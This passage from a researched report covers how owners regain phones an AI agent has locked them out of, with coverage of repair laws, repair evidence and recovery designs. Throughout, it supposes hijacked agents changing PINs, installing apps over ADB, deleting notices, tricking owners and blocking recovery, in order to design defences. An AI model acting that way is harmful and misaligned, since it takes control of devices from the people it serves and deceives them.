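ADB, a tool for controlling an Android phone from a computer, can install unregistered apps with no restart and no wait (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google's new Android sideloading rules are live*). The owner first has to turn on USB debugging and approve the computer on the phone's screen. If they have told the phone to always trust their laptop, an agent on that laptop could install an app the next time they plug the phone in. People who don't develop apps are safer keeping USB debugging off.

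The new rules should rarely matter to someone removing an agent, because uninstalling an app doesn't require the advanced flow. They could cause a day's delay if the owner needs an unregistered clean-up tool. Siddiqui also reports that unregistered apps already on a phone keep working but can't update until the owner uses one of the permitted routes. An unregistered security app could therefore become out of date without the owner realising why.

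Opponents are more worried about who controls the lock. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rules, argues that Google is irrevocably taking away people's right to run whatever software they choose. This is overstated, since the advanced flow and ADB both exist. The developers of F-Droid, a collection of open-source apps, make a stronger point in *Google Unveils Its "Advanced Flow" for Unverified Third-Party App Installation*. The flow is part of Google Play Services, not Android itself, so Google can change or remove it without an operating system update or the owner's consent.

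### What the repair laws give a locked-out owner

No repair law in the European Union, California, New York or Oregon gives a locked-out owner a clear right to a tool that resets a password or removes an account lock, though Oregon's comes closest.

| Law | What it offers | Limit on security tools | Right to a reset tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU repair directive | Repair by the maker at a reasonable price | Makers can justify some locks | No clear right |
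| California | Parts, tools and manuals | Excludes overriding anti-theft locks without the owner's permission | No clear right |
| New York | Parts, tools and manuals | Excludes passwords and security codes | No |
| Oregon | The same, plus a ban on most parts pairing | Excludes overriding anti-theft or privacy locks without the owner's permission | Possibly, if authorised shops have the tool |
| US copyright exemptions | Permission to bypass some software locks | No duty to supply tools | No |

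The EU directive has applied since 31 July 2026 (European Commission, *Directive on repair of goods*). Each member state has to write it into national law, but by late September 18 of the 27 had not reported fully doing so (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026). An owner's rights may therefore still depend on where they live.

The directive covers phones, tablets and household appliances such as washing machines, but not ordinary laptops or desktop computers. Makers have to repair the products it covers even after the legal guarantee ends. They also can't refuse to repair a phone just because someone else, such as a local shop, has already repaired it.

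The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on common rules promoting the repair of goods* (2024) bans hardware and software techniques that impede repair, unless "legitimate and objective factors" justify them. It gives intellectual property as an example but doesn't mention theft. A manufacturer would very likely argue that preventing theft justifies an account lock, and would have a good case.

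Even without that exception, the duty to repair probably doesn't cover a lockout. The opening notes in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1799* (2024) tie the duty to whatever the EU's design rules for each product already make repairable, which for phones mostly means parts such as batteries and screens. A lock that requires a password is also working as designed, so its maker could say there is no defect to repair.

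Those design rules require makers to supply 15 types of spare part to professional repairers but only five to owners and volunteer repair cafés, by the count of Right to Repair Europe, a campaign group. The rules don't ban parts pairing, but they require makers to give professionals the software for it, according to iFixit's *Ecodesign for Smartphones Now in Effect*. The Commission has to review the rules by September 2027 and consider banning parts pairing.

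Compliance also looks poor. *One Year Into EU Ecodesign Rules* (Opsomer, 2026) reports that 80% of smartphones still lack the repair information the rules require. Opsomer works for iFixit, which sells parts and tools and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but anyone can check whether a manufacturer's website has a repair manual.

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024) goes further than the EU on parts pairing. For devices first made and sold after 1 January 2025, makers can't use parts pairing to block a working replacement part, reduce performance or show misleading warnings that the owner can't dismiss. The act excludes video game consoles and electric toothbrushes.

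The act's wording also helps someone locked out by an agent. Makers have to share repair "documentation", which the act defines to include security codes and passwords. They don't have to share anything that would override anti-theft or privacy measures "that the owner sets" without the owner's authorisation. If an agent changed the PIN, the owner didn't set it, and an owner who asks for help is presumably authorising the override.

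But makers have to share only what they already give their authorised repairers. If Apple doesn't let those repairers remove an account lock, it doesn't have to let an independent shop in Portland do so. The act also doesn't specify how a customer should prove ownership. Only the state's attorney general can seek the act's penalties of up to $1,000 a day, so an owner who disagreed with a maker might wait a long time for an answer.

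California requires makers to supply parts, tools and manuals for seven years after they stop making a product with a wholesale price of $100 or more. Its law has a similar exception for anti-theft measures. New York's bill originally went further, requiring makers to supply what a repairer needed to reset a security lock. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2022, legislators agreed to remove the part that would have helped locked-out owners most, the requirement to provide passwords, security codes and ways to override security features.

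Federal copyright law is another obstacle, because Section 1201 of the Copyright Act bans people from bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software in a phone. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. One of the current exemptions, from October 2024, lets people bypass a lock when this is necessary to repair a consumer device they lawfully own. Another lets them "unlock" a phone to connect it to a different mobile network, but it does not cover getting past a forgotten passcode.

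The repair exemption might protect an owner who gets around a lock that an agent has set. But most owners don't know how to do this themselves, and the exemption doesn't require the maker to help them or generally allow anyone to sell them a tool for the job.

### Evidence from repairers and manufacturers

*Nixing the Fix*, the US Federal Trade Commission's May 2021 report to Congress on repair restrictions, found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications. Manufacturers had argued that independent shops would put customers' data at risk, but they had not shown that these shops were any less careful than authorised ones.

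That July, the commission voted unanimously to enforce the law more actively. In 2022 it acted against Harley-Davidson, Weber and a maker of Westinghouse generators over warranty terms that discouraged independent repair. In January 2025 it sued the tractor maker Deere for allegedly keeping essential repair software from farmers and independent shops. Apple began selling parts and lending tools to owners in 2022, probably in part because of pressure from shareholders and state legislatures.

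The commission's finding is good evidence against treating every independent repairer as a security risk, but much weaker evidence for giving repairers tools that remove account locks. A thief who stole an honest shop's password could use it to unlock hundreds of stolen phones.

Both independent and official repairers have abused customers' trust. In 2022, researchers at the University of Guelph in Canada took laptops containing invented personal files to repair shops. They recovered usable logs from 12 visits. Technicians had looked at personal data in six of these, and two shops had copied some of it. In 2016, technicians at an official Apple repair contractor posted a customer's private photos to her Facebook account, and Apple later paid her a settlement.

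Manufacturers have some evidence that tampered parts can be dangerous. In 2017, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel built a malicious chip into a replacement touchscreen. The chip could record what someone typed, install apps and take over the device. The attack is possible, but there is no good evidence that it happens often in real repairs. A criminal would have to get a tampered screen into a particular person's phone, and sending a fake email would usually be easier.

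Google justifies checking apps partly by citing its finding that malware is 90 times as common from outside sources as on Google Play, a figure repeated in daily.dev's *Android developer verification*. The danger depends on how common malware is on Google Play. If one in 100,000 installs from Google Play were malicious, the rate elsewhere would be about one in 1,100. The figure also comes from a company that earns money from its own store, and it doesn't measure how effective developer verification will be at stopping that malware.

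The best evidence that account locks deter theft is an early drop in iPhone robberies that didn't occur with Samsung phones. The locks also create waste. In 2019, Peter Schindler, founder of the Colorado refurbisher Wireless Alliance, told iFixit that his company received 4,000 to 6,000 locked iPhones a month.

Many of those phones probably came from people who forgot to sign out before donating them, but some could have been stolen, and a refurbisher often can't tell which. The figure is old, and it doesn't include locked phones that owners put in a drawer, where a phone locked by an agent might well end up. Nobody has a reliable national total.

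In 2024 Apple made it easier to repair iPhones with used Apple parts, but it also extended Activation Lock, its account lock, to those parts. A part from a locked phone won't calibrate fully in another phone. This should make stolen phones less valuable to break up, but it also makes refurbishers' locked phones less useful for parts.

### Designs that could serve both aims

A fair recovery system would let an owner back in without helping an agent or a thief. Four designs are worth considering.

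| Design | Could an agent acting as the owner use it? | Could a thief use it? | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press, then erasure | Only by tricking the owner | Yes | Files without a backup |
| Waiting period with notice | Yes, if it can hide the notice | Yes, if the owner misses the notice | Time |
| Proof of purchase | Yes, if it finds the receipt and can apply online | Sometimes, with a forged receipt | Finding the receipt |
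| Accredited repairer | Only by deceiving someone | Sometimes, with false documents | A fee and some privacy |

Some Android phones already use physical presence and erasure to protect the bootloader. The owner connects the phone to a computer, sends an unlock command, and confirms it with the phone's buttons. The phone erases its data before accepting another operating system. An agent on the computer could send the command but not press the buttons, and a thief who unlocked the phone this way would not get the owner's data.

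Erasing the phone when someone unlocks it with two buttons is a good way to protect a bootloader, but it would be a bad way to remove an account lock. A thief who wants to sell a phone doesn't need the data, so an account lock that anyone could clear with two buttons wouldn't deter theft. An agent might also persuade the phone's owner to press the buttons by claiming that the phone needed a security update. The confirmation screen should therefore come from the bootloader, which the agent can't alter, and state plainly that the phone is about to erase everything.

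A waiting period protects the owner only if the owner learns of the request. Google's advanced flow has a wait, but Forsythe's description doesn't include a notice to another device. If the notice goes to a mailbox the agent has access to, the agent can delete it. If it goes somewhere the agent can't reach, and the owner has an 80% chance of seeing it on any given day, a one-day wait leaves a 20% chance that the request succeeds unnoticed. A three-day wait leaves less than 1% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The real risk over three days would be higher, because an owner who misses the notice on Monday may be on holiday all week.

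The notice must also include a way to object, but an agent could use it to block the owner's own request, as it could with Google's recovery notices. Objecting should therefore require something the agent doesn't have, such as a hardware key or a call from a trusted contact.

Apple accepts proof of purchase from people who can't get past Activation Lock. This is fair to someone who bought the phone new and kept the receipt, but hard on people who got theirs as a gift or bought it second-hand. Scammers have forged receipts to get stolen phones unlocked. An agent may not need to forge one, since the real receipt is often in the owner's email and the serial number is in the device's settings. Makers could prevent this by requiring the owner to bring the phone and photo identification to a shop.

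The maker doesn't have to own that shop. Oregon already requires independent repairers to hold a certificate of technical competence, and the EU's rules for basic mobile phones let makers ask for proof of competence and insurance. Meeting either requirement does little to show that a repairer is honest. The American system for car locksmiths is a better model. Locksmiths who pass a background check can get key codes from carmakers through a national registry, and they have to record the customer's identity and proof of ownership.

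A phone version could combine all four designs. The owner would bring the phone and identification to an accredited shop, where the repairer would connect it by cable and confirm it was physically there. The maker would notify every contact detail on the account, including any changed in the past month, and wait three days. If nobody objected, the maker would erase the phone and remove the lock. A daily cap on unlocks per shop would limit the damage if someone stole a repairer's password.

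An agent could email the shop and pay the bill, but it couldn't hand over the phone. A thief could hand it over, but would have to show false identification and hope the real owner ignored several messages. The system would be less convenient than a reset link, particularly for someone who lives far from a shop, so it should be a last resort for people who have no other way to regain access.

None of this would recover encrypted files, nor should it, because a master key for repairers would also be extremely valuable to thieves and hijacked agents. Someone who wants to recover their photos as well as their phone still needs a backup.
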